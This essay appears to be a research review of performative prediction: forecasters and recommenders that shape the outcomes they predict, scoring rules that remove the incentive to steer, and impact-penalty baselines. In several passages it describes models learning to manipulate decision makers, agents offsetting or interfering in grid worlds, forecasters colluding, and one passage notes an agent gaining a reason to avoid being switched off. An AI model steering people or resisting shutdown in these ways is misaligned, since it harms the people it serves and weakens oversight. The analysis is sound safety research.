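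How much this matters depends on the question. An oracle that names the most profitable company gives the same answer whether or not anyone reads it, because publication only increases that company's profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". In the turnout example, a forecast that more than 40% of citizens will vote stays correct after publication, but publishing a forecast of 50% makes it wrong.

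Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The developer keeps training the model while it is in use, but only on randomly selected cases, where the model's output must not influence the correct answer. Paul Christiano had described a similar procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital. He stressed that the cases should be selected after the model has answered. The model then cannot predict which answers will be used for training, and the training cases do not differ systematically from the rest.

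Withholding an answer works only if no other prediction replaces it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. Several independent forecasters could cause the same problem by accident. If three polling firms each withhold their forecasts in different elections, each firm trains on elections in which voters have read the other two firms' forecasts.

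The design also discards most of the data. A forecaster who withholds one national forecast in ten, in a country that votes every four years, gets one usable result every forty years. Withholding forecasts from individual districts would be quicker, if voters there do not hear the forecasts for other districts. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so users see all of them. This saves data, but the quality of the answers again depends on a simulated reference population.

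### Patients without a risk score

Withholding is more practical when a model makes predictions about many separate people, as in medicine. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. If they give blood-pressure drugs to patients with high scores, fewer of those patients fall ill, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving a random group of patients without scores and training each new version of the model on them alone. These patients receive the care that was usual before the score existed. Patients who were scored but not treated cannot replace them, because doctors left them untreated for a reason, often a low score.

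This application also shows when to publish a forecast for the reference population. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A performatively stable score might be 30%, which leads to partial treatment that leaves the patient's risk at exactly 30%. The score is accurate but unhelpful, because a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know the untreated risk. An official deciding how many ballot papers to print instead needs a forecast of turnout once everyone has seen the forecast.

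The held-out patients bear the cost. If n of N patients go without a score, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger group deprives more patients of the score but makes it more accurate for everyone else. If the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best group size grows with the square root of N. A population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

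Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, they estimated that about 10,000 of 400,000 women (2.6%) should go without a score. They expected about 8,200 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years, and their estimates imply that withholding the score would add at most a few dozen cases. They had no access to the original patient data, so they estimated the model's learning curve from synthetic data.

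They argue that failing to hold patients out can be unethical, because the score then becomes less accurate for everybody. Under their assumptions, the excess cost of a well-run holdout scheme grows as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the developer never updates the model, or retrains it on treated patients, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. An eightfold increase in population therefore multiplies the excess cost by four with the holdout scheme and by at least eight with either alternative. The argument does not apply where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

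The scheme also assumes that the score does not affect the held-out patients indirectly. A doctor who has seen thousands of scores may learn to guess the scores of held-out patients and treat them accordingly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients. This separation would be harder on a social network, because users without personal recommendations still read what their friends share, and the recommender chose much of what those friends saw.

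## Can competition between predictors remove the incentive?

To score a predictor on a population it did not influence, a developer has to withhold some forecasts or simulate people who never saw one. A developer who makes predictors compete can instead score them on people who have read their forecasts.

Some kinds of competition leave the incentive in place. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) studies two platforms that each minimize their own prediction error while their predictions shape the data, as the forecasts of rival election forecasters might. Each platform can still gain by making the data easier to predict. To remove that gain, the developer has to change how the predictors are rewarded.

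### Why honest forecasts stop paying

A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for a forecast p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p, so that no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The negative squared error is strictly proper. But as the turnout example showed, the expected squared error is (p − q)² plus the variance q(1 − q), and the forecaster can also reduce the variance if q depends on p.

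Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, equals the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so the turnout forecaster would no longer publish 100%. But the highest-scoring forecast is still about 91%, which leads about 80% of citizens to vote, while the forecast that would come true is 62.5%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, people could respond to forecasts in such a way that only one forecast would come true, but a different one scores better. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never comes true, unless it lies at one end of the scale.

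They also put an upper limit on the best forecast's error. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the forecast's error is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from one half. In the earlier coin-flip example, the slope is one quarter and the best forecast is 70%, so the limit is 5 percentage points, which equals the actual error. Across 948 randomly generated linear responses with five possible outcomes, the best forecasts were on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the stable forecast, measured as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities.

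For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes, if the developer knows a limit on the slope. But the rule makes the stakes very uneven. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy has the same defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

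Even a perfectly accurate forecaster may have preferences about what happens. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under squared error, the forecaster prefers 10% or 90% to 60%, and is indifferent between 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail.

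### A forecast for each possible decision

Some forecasts affect the outcome only through one decision. In that case, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each option, and these forecasts have no further influence once the decision is fixed. But the forecaster can still influence the decision.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the lowest expected error is exactly 70%. Because that is not above the threshold, these patients get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

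Suppose the forecaster instead reports the risk of death both with and without extra care, and the doctors choose the option with the lower reported risk. If it honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without, the patients get extra care and its expected squared error is 0.16. If it falsely reports 95% with extra care, the doctors withhold that care. The false prediction is then never tested, and the forecaster is scored only on its honest 90%, for an expected squared error of 0.09.

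Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no solution for a single forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Researchers later found two ways to avoid it by changing these conditions. The decision maker can pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is, but this requires putting a value on every outcome. Alternatively, the decision maker can give every option some chance of being chosen and give more weight to scores on the rarely chosen ones, but in the hospital this would mean sometimes deliberately withholding care.

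### Paying forecasters for the difference

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one for being more accurate than the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, q),

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score, q is the true probability under the chosen option, and the sum runs over the other forecasters. The scores always add up to zero. If the doctors choose an option whose result is easier to predict, all forecasters make smaller errors and the differences between them stay the same.

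The decision maker also judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it. The table shows what happens with two forecasters, A and B. Each pair of forecasts lists the risk of death with extra care first, then without it.

| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Decision | A's error | B's error | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
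| 95%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% | No extra care | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 90% | No extra care | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 | +0.64 |

In the third row, both forecasters tell the lie that benefited a single forecaster. If they were scored separately, neither would gain by changing its forecast, since telling the truth about extra care would raise its error from 0.09 to 0.16. Under relative scoring, B can score 0.56 by telling the truth, which produces the second row. The doctors believe B because its forecast is more favourable.

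In the fourth row, both forecasters tell the opposite lie and make withholding care look safe. B can then earn 0.64 by correcting its own forecast, which doesn't change the decision because the doctors still go by A's.

Hudson's main theorem generalizes the example. It assumes at least two forecasters who all know the true probabilities under every option, and a decision maker who can rank any two sets of probabilities consistently. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and all forecasters report honestly about that option. The forecasters have no reason to lie about the other options, but small errors about them may go uncorrected. A large error is risky, because a rival may be able to get that option chosen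 and profit from the error.

A second theorem states that a symmetric scoring rule can do this for every consistent ranking a decision maker might have only if it has the form above, possibly with an added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

An ordinary forecasting contest, for example, does not provide them. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), when a contest has many entrants relative to the number of events, entrants do best by assigning a probability of 1 to one outcome, and whoever guessed right wins. Hudson's rule rewards forecasters for their margin rather than for coming first, so they gain nothing from taking risks to stand out.

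### Putting the forecasts to use

A decision maker may want to use the other forecasts as well as the most favourable one. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximizers meet. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best option.

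A forecaster can still influence the outcome when the options are described vaguely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each restaurant but not each dish. The forecaster could predict an unpleasant meal, which leads the diner to order something cheap and makes the prediction come true. Describing the options in more detail reduces this influence, but there may then be very many of them. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, the first version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proves that the decision maker can repeatedly split the options into halves and ask what would happen if the final choice came from each half, so a thousand options take ten comparisons.

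If the decision maker also needs reliable forecasts for options they don't take, they can choose at random among several acceptable options. Under some further conditions, forecasters then have to be honest about every option that could be chosen. This never requires the decision maker to risk a disastrous option, unlike earlier proposals based on random choice.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities. A decision maker with randomly generated preferences saw the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions that looked better.

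The forecasting models trained on a standard loss, and the training algorithm also accounted for how a forecast changed the decision. This deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the decision maker. Ordinary training usually leaves out a forecast's effect on the decision, but Hudson lists other ways the behaviour could arise. For instance, a model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or a developer might select models by their accuracy after deployment.

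The first experiment compared this training with two versions of relative scoring. In the "exact" version, the model was scored against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, the model produced two slightly different forecasts using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a report on the project, points out that dropout avoids the need to train a second model.

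Without relative scoring, the model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the decision maker chose. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose, then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With either version of relative scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Hudson compared the two versions of relative scoring with a simpler method, which removes the reward for influence by leaving the forecast's effect on the decision out of the training calculation. The exact version performed like removing the reward, because the two produce almost the same adjustments to the model. The dropout version reduced the manipulation faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results.

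The published version of the paper reports that the dropout version's advantage over simple removal is statistically significant, but its advantage over the exact version is not. The experiment therefore doesn't show that competition by itself makes forecasters unlearn manipulation faster. The improvement may have come from the disagreement between the two forecasts. Hudson speculates that this disagreement gives the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen, which lets training correct the forecasts for that action. If so, the improvement came from an incentive to influence which action is taken, which relative scoring is supposed to remove.

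The results held up when Hudson changed the decision rule, the scoring rule and the number of forecasters, and when the models trained on historical data first. But the networks and the environment were very simple, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings with real data.

### Unequal knowledge, shared errors and collusion

The theorem's least realistic assumption is that all forecasters know the same things. Suppose B knows little about the patients and puts their risk of death at 55% with extra care and 50% without. If A reports honestly, the patients get extra care and A scores 0.12, the square of B's 35-point error. If A claims that 95% would die with extra care, the doctors withhold it, because B's 50% is now the most favourable forecast. A then scores 0.16, because B's error without extra care is 40 points. A no longer gains from making the result easier to predict, but it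 does gain from steering the doctors toward the result that B predicts worst.

Hudson regards this as the main gap in the theory. It is less of a concern when both forecasts come from one model. The two forecasts differed somewhat in the dropout experiment, and this did not produce dishonesty. That result is reassuring about small random differences, but it is little evidence about how a forecaster would behave if it knew where its rival was ignorant.

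Using one model for both forecasters makes shared errors more likely. If both forecasts contain the same mistake, both scores are zero and the decision maker sees the forecasters agree. Training can still correct the mistake for actions that are taken, because either forecaster would score higher by becoming more accurate while the other stayed the same. If an action is never taken, there is no outcome to reveal the mistake.

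Two forecasters who care only about their scores gain nothing by colluding, since one can win only what the other loses. In groups of three or more, cooperation can help. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts works for groups of any size if forecasters can form coalitions, because the honest ones can then jointly correct a misleading average. These results don't cover forecasters that have learned to want something other than a high score, or a model that expects its copy to make the same forecast it does. Such a model would expect a score of zero whatever it forecast, so it would have no reason either to lie or to be honest. Freezing the copy avoids this in training, but a model may reason differently once it is in use.

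The theorems also describe equilibria but do not show that learning forecasters will reach them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists zero-sum competition as a potential solution when there are several predictors, and notes that competition between them can become unstable.

### Forecasts that everybody reads

No single decision maker stands between the turnout forecast and the voters, so the newspaper cannot ask for a forecast for each decision. Relative scoring still changes the result. Suppose A publishes a forecast p, and B sees it and submits a sealed forecast of its own. B influences nobody, so it does best to report the turnout g that A's forecast will produce. B's expected error is then g(1 − g) and A's is g(1 − g) + (g − p)², which leaves A with a score of

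−(g − p)².

A therefore publishes 62.5%, the forecast that comes true. A penalty on the shift gave the same result only with exactly the right weight, and setting that weight required knowing how many citizens would have voted without a forecast. Competition doesn't require knowing that number. Turnout still rises from 50% to 62.5%, because competition removes only the forecaster's reason to move turnout, and publishing the forecast still affects it. In the bank example, all three forecasts that come true would earn A a score of zero, so A would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

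In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) construct a similar score with a single forecaster. They first extend the impossibility result, showing that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct forecasts if the forecast can affect the choice of option at all, even when each option's result does not depend on the forecast. They then propose estimating how variable the outcomes are and subtracting this from the forecaster's error. This leaves the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so the forecaster gains nothing from more predictable outcomes.

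The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same decision. A hospital with many similar patients has them, but a newspaper forecasting what will happen to one bank does not. The method also gives the forecaster no reason to be truthful about options that nobody takes. If it falsely claims that extra care is useless and correctly predicts that 90% of patients will die without it, its expected penalty is zero, the same as if it were completely honest. Under Hudson's rule, a second, equally well-informed forecaster would gain 0.56 by exposing that lie, so the lie would not last.

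## Is there a well-defined baseline to measure the shift against?

Penalizing the shift, or scoring on a reference population, requires knowing what people would have done without the predictor. Developers don't need this baseline to score competing forecasters. In a simulated world, a designer can define it exactly by giving the system a "do nothing" action and replaying events. On a platform with many millions of users, there are several possible baselines, none of them obviously right, and a predictor learns different behaviour depending on which one is used.

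### How far a wrong baseline moves the forecast

In the turnout example, 50% of citizens would vote without a forecast, and a forecast p leads g(p) = 0.25 + 0.6p of them to vote. Suppose the developer believes that undisturbed turnout is b and penalizes the squared distance from b with a weight of λ = 1. For values of b between one third and 0.6, the best forecast is

p = (1.2b − 0.4)/0.32.

| Assumed baseline | Forecast | Turnout | Forecast minus turnout |
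|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 40% | −15 points |
| 45% | 43.8% | 51.3% | −7.5 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 55% | 81.3% | 73.8% | +7.5 points |
| 60% | 100% | 85% | +15 points |

If the developer assumes a baseline of 40% instead of 50%, the forecast falls from 62.5% to 25%, and turnout falls to 40%. Turnout then matches the assumed baseline, so the penalty is zero and seems to be working perfectly. But the forecast has kept a tenth of all citizens at home, and its performative risk of 0.2625 is the highest any forecast could have.

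The penalized objective shows why. With λ = 1, it equals

(g − p)² + (1 − 2b)g + b².

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second disappears only if b is 0.5. It rewards the forecaster for lowering turnout if b is below 0.5 and for raising turnout if b is above 0.5. A heavier penalty reduces the sensitivity but doesn't remove it: the same ten-point mistake moves the forecast by 37.5 points at λ = 1, by 23 points at λ = 2, and by 17 points even if the weight is unlimited. The mistake has less effect if the forecaster is scored directly on the reference population, where it moves the forecast from 50% to 40% and turnout from 55% to 49%.

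### Six candidates

Let s₀ be the state of the world when the system starts, and sₜ the state t steps later. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the system does nothing for one step, and Nᵗ(s₀) the state after t such steps. R and π̄ are defined the same way, except that the system makes random recommendations (R) or follows a default policy that the developer trusts (π̄).

| Baseline | Formula | What the developer must know | What it rewards |
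|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | What people were like before the system's first use | Preventing change, whoever causes it |
| System never acted | Nᵗ(s₀) | The whole course of events without the system | Undoing the system's own results |
| System skipped its last action | N(sₜ₋₁) | What would happen if the system paused now | Moving people a long way in small steps |
| Random recommendations | Rᵗ(s₀) | How people respond to random content | Keeping people as random content would make them |
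| Trusted default policy | π̄ᵗ(s₀) | Which policy deserves trust, and how people respond to it | Reproducing that policy's effects, including any harm |
| Previously deployed model | D(θₜ₋₁) | Only the data that the model now in use produces | Steady drift |

The first three come from research on impact penalties, which are meant to stop an artificial agent from making unnecessary changes to its surroundings while it does a task. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls the choice among them the baseline problem.

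### Blocking changes that others cause

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared these three baselines in small grid worlds. Their agent received

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation from it and β is a weight. Their preferred measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline.

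In one of the worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal equally fast with or without touching the sushi. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so a penalty based on the starting state penalizes the agent when the customer eats. The agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. This behaviour disappeared when they used either of the other two baselines, because the customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

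Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) turned this into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty. If the agent can then do better than it would by following the default course of action, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

The turnout forecaster can fail this test. Suppose that 40% of citizens voted in the last election before the newspaper began to publish forecasts, and that interest in politics has since grown, so that 50% would now vote without a forecast. A developer who uses the earlier election as the baseline sets b to 0.4. If the objective leaves out accuracy, the penalty is 0.01 when the forecaster publishes nothing and zero when it publishes 25%. The penalty therefore rewards the forecaster for cancelling a change it did not cause. The same happens if the developer misestimates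 what turnout would be without a forecast.

### Undoing one's own results

In another of the 2018 grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and then has nothing left to do until the episode ends after 20 steps.

If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so under the never-acted baseline an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. The agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The starting-state baseline did not cause offsetting, because the vase was intact at the start.

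Offsetting also depends on the measure of deviation. It occurred with a version of relative reachability that counts a state as partly lost when it takes longer to reach, but not with one that counts only states the agent can no longer reach. The second version did not penalize taking a vase off a belt, because that action is reversible.

A system that influences people could offset its results in the same way. Suppose a tutoring system is rewarded when a pupil passes an exam, and penalized for as long as the pupil's beliefs differ from what they would have been without the system. After the exam, the system could reduce its penalty by confusing the pupil. Naiff and Goel add that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it.

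But offsetting can also be useful. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, which is what its owner would want.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. The open door was only a means to get to the shop, whereas the intact vase was the reason for taking it off the belt. A baseline can't make this distinction, since it describes only a state of the world. One remedy is to keep the never-acted baseline and reward the agent for every step at which the task remains done, so that breaking the vase would cost it more than it saves. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

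- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task.
- Many tasks have no clear point at which they are done.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The second objection applies to most recommenders, because showing people things they like is never finished.

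### Counting only the last action

The last-action baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on the last step. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt only once, when it does so. From the next step on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. In the 2018 experiments, this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action or penalize inaction.

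However, an agent could put a vase on the belt and escape the penalty. The vase is still intact one step later, and when it does break, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Comparing a rollout that starts after the action with one that starts from the baseline state shows that the vase will break.

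Rollouts do not solve the open-door problem, because they penalize the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the default policy from the beginning of the episode, which brings back the never-acted baseline and its incentive to offset.

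A recommender can also avoid most of the penalty by nudging people a little every day. Suppose the penalty is the squared shift in a user's opinion on some scale. A single shift of 100 units has a penalty of 10,000, but a hundred daily shifts of one unit have a total penalty of only 100, because each day's baseline already includes the previous days' shifts. Rollouts would reveal this problem only if they showed that today's nudge has effects beyond today's shift.

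Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then undo temporary changes, such as an open door, without a reason to reverse older ones. The comparison would still miss effects that appear after the period ends, and someone has to choose the period's length. A few minutes would be enough for a door, but a news feed's effect on political opinions may take months to appear.

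### Predictors without an off switch

The never-acted and last-action baselines assume that the system can choose to do nothing, but inaction is sometimes impossible or harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so a last-action baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

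Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy, so a developer who follows them has to defend the chosen policy as good. They point out that designing such a baseline from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say the baseline should represent whatever happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. They assume that this default is given and leave open how to choose it, so a developer still has to work out what would have happened anyway.

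A newspaper can decide not to publish a forecast, but a social network has to show posts in some order and a bank has to treat loan applicants in some way, so they have no equivalent of not publishing. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes an earlier method that treats the population as undisturbed when the deployed model has all its parameters set to zero. This works under the method's assumption that people's data shift in proportion to the parameters. But a credit model with all-zero parameters gives every applicant the same score, and a bank that used it would still have a lending policy, to which applicants would respond.

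Studies of recommenders usually use random recommendations as a substitute baseline, as Carroll and colleagues did in their 2022 penalty study. But random recommendations also influence users by giving them an impression of what content exists, and that impression depends on the catalogue. If nine tenths of the videos on a platform are about football, random recommendations will mostly show football, and the "natural" preferences measured with them will reflect what creators chose to upload.

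Another possible baseline is what people would watch if no recommender existed. *To Recommend or Not* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) models this, representing tastes and films as positions on a scale. People searching on their own know their tastes but have only a rough impression of each film, for example from trailers, while a recommender has accurate information about the films but only a rough estimate of each person's tastes.

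Suppose the average film and the average taste are both at 0, the catalogue is very large, and all the variances in the model are equal. A person whose taste is at 2 and who treats trailers as accurate will on average choose a film at 1, because a film that looks extreme in its trailer is usually less extreme in reality. A recommender that treats its estimate of the person's taste as accurate will on average pick a film at 2. The recommender therefore makes this person's viewing more extreme than unaided search would.

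Now suppose that both correct for noise by moving their estimates towards the average, a standard technique called shrinkage. The results then swap, so the person finds films at 2 without help and the recommender supplies films at 1. Whether the recommender pushes this viewer outward or inward therefore depends on how cleverly people would search without it, which nobody has observed.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) removed the user's choices instead of the recommender. Some bots followed users' viewing paths, while others followed only the recommendations, according to fixed rules. The rule-following bots saw less partisan videos, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. The study concludes that the recommender, if anything, moderated what these users saw, and attributes the difference to their own preferences.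 This is good evidence about whether the recommendations made viewing more or less partisan, but it doesn't give the baseline that a penalty needs, because the users may have acquired some of those preferences from earlier recommendations.

Even with data from a randomized trial, a developer needs further assumptions to calculate the effect of a model that was not in the trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) sets out three such assumptions for models that support decisions, for example in medicine. The first is that correct predictions do no harm. The second is that people trust a better model more, so that its correct predictions help more and its mistakes hurt more. The third is that there is a "neutral prediction", for which the model's performance makes no difference to the outcome. The third assumption is hard to apply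 to a recommender, since every list of posts favours some content over the rest.

### People who have already been shaped

A platform could try to create a baseline by switching its algorithm off for a random group of users. An experiment on the social network X shows what this can miss. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed that showed posts only from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

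| Difference between the groups after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |

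The middle column compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed. The right-hand column makes the same comparison for people who started on the algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed made political attitudes more conservative but did not measurably change party identification. The reverse switch had no comparable effect.

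Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was switched off, so the accounts still appeared in the chronological feed. A platform that had run only the second half of the experiment might have concluded that its algorithm had no influence on these attitudes, and then adopted a baseline that already included the algorithm's influence.

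One weakness in comparing the two halves is that participants had chosen their original feed or left the default in place. Only 24% were using the chronological feed, and these people may be easier to influence than the rest. Random assignment makes each half of the experiment reliable by itself, but it doesn't rule out this explanation of the difference between them.

Newcomers would make a cleaner reference population. The holdout scheme for pre-eclampsia risk scores has this advantage, because a new group of women becomes pregnant every year. But most adults who might join a large social network have already used it or a similar one, or get news from people who use one.

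### Other systems and individual people

The never-acted baseline removes one system and leaves all others in place, so it can miss a shift that several systems cause together. Suppose two newspapers both forecast 80% turnout, citizens respond to the average of the forecasts they see, and turnout is 73%. If either newspaper had stayed silent, citizens would have seen only the other's 80%, and turnout would still have been 73%. Measured against this baseline, neither newspaper caused any shift, even though together they raised turnout by 23 points, from 50% to 73%.

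A regulator could compare the result with a world in which neither newspaper published and divide the 23 points between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which they could have joined, would assign 11.5 points to each. To calculate it, the regulator would have to estimate turnout for every combination of forecasters. With ten platforms competing for the same users, there are 1,024 combinations, and hardly any have ever existed.

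A developer also has to decide whether to measure the shift in the population or in each person. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, any action eventually changes almost everything, so a penalty based on a single alternative course of events discourages the agent from acting at all. Following earlier work on low-impact systems, they suggest comparing probabilities instead. The distribution map already has this form because it describes how a whole population behaves.

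But population figures can hide most of the influence on individuals. When the forecaster publishes 50%, turnout rises from 50% to 55%. Perhaps the forecast changed the behaviour of only 5% of citizens, all of whom decided to vote. Turnout would also be 55% if half of all citizens had decided to vote because of the forecast and another 45% had decided to stay at home. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains that even a perfect randomized trial can only set limits on the share of people whose behaviour changed, in this case 5% and 95%, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Information about individuals can narrow these limits but may not determine the exact share. Effects on the whole population don't have this problem, so a baseline for average turnout is measurable at least in principle.

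### Anchoring to the last deployment

The previously deployed model is the easiest baseline to use. The developer already has data on the population it produced and doesn't need to imagine a world without the system. The penalty for the forecast at election t becomes

λ(g(pₜ) − g(pₜ₋₁))².

Suppose λ is 10 and nobody published a forecast before the first election. The forecaster begins with 42.6%, and turnout is 50.6%. With a baseline fixed at 50%, it would publish the same figure forever. With the moving baseline, the next penalty is measured from 50.6%, so the forecaster publishes a slightly higher figure. The forecast rises at every election and reaches 100% at the 27th, when turnout is 85%. Turnout never changes by more than 2.5 points between consecutive elections. Multiplying λ by ten delays this outcome to about the 270th election but doesn't change it.

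The drift continues because a squared penalty is almost flat around its baseline. Halving a small step halves the forecaster's gain from steering but divides the penalty by four. The gain therefore always exceeds the penalty for a small enough step, and the baseline then moves to the new position. A cap on each step has a similar weakness, since a limit of one point per election allows 35 points in 35 elections. A platform that updates its model every week would take 35 steps in eight months.

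A penalty on the unsquared shift can stop the forecaster from drifting, because it penalizes even a small shift in proportion to its size. In the turnout example, a weight above about 0.31 prevents the first step and therefore all later ones. But the penalty creates no incentive to undo a change in turnout that an earlier model has already caused, because the baseline then includes that change.

The method that Du and colleagues developed shows how such an anchor works in practice. Performative Trust-Region Optimization searches for a better model without assuming any particular form for people's response. It divides the performative risk into the same two parts as the split into learning and steering. Each round has four steps:

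1. The developer collects data under the present model and calculates how nearby models would perform on those data.
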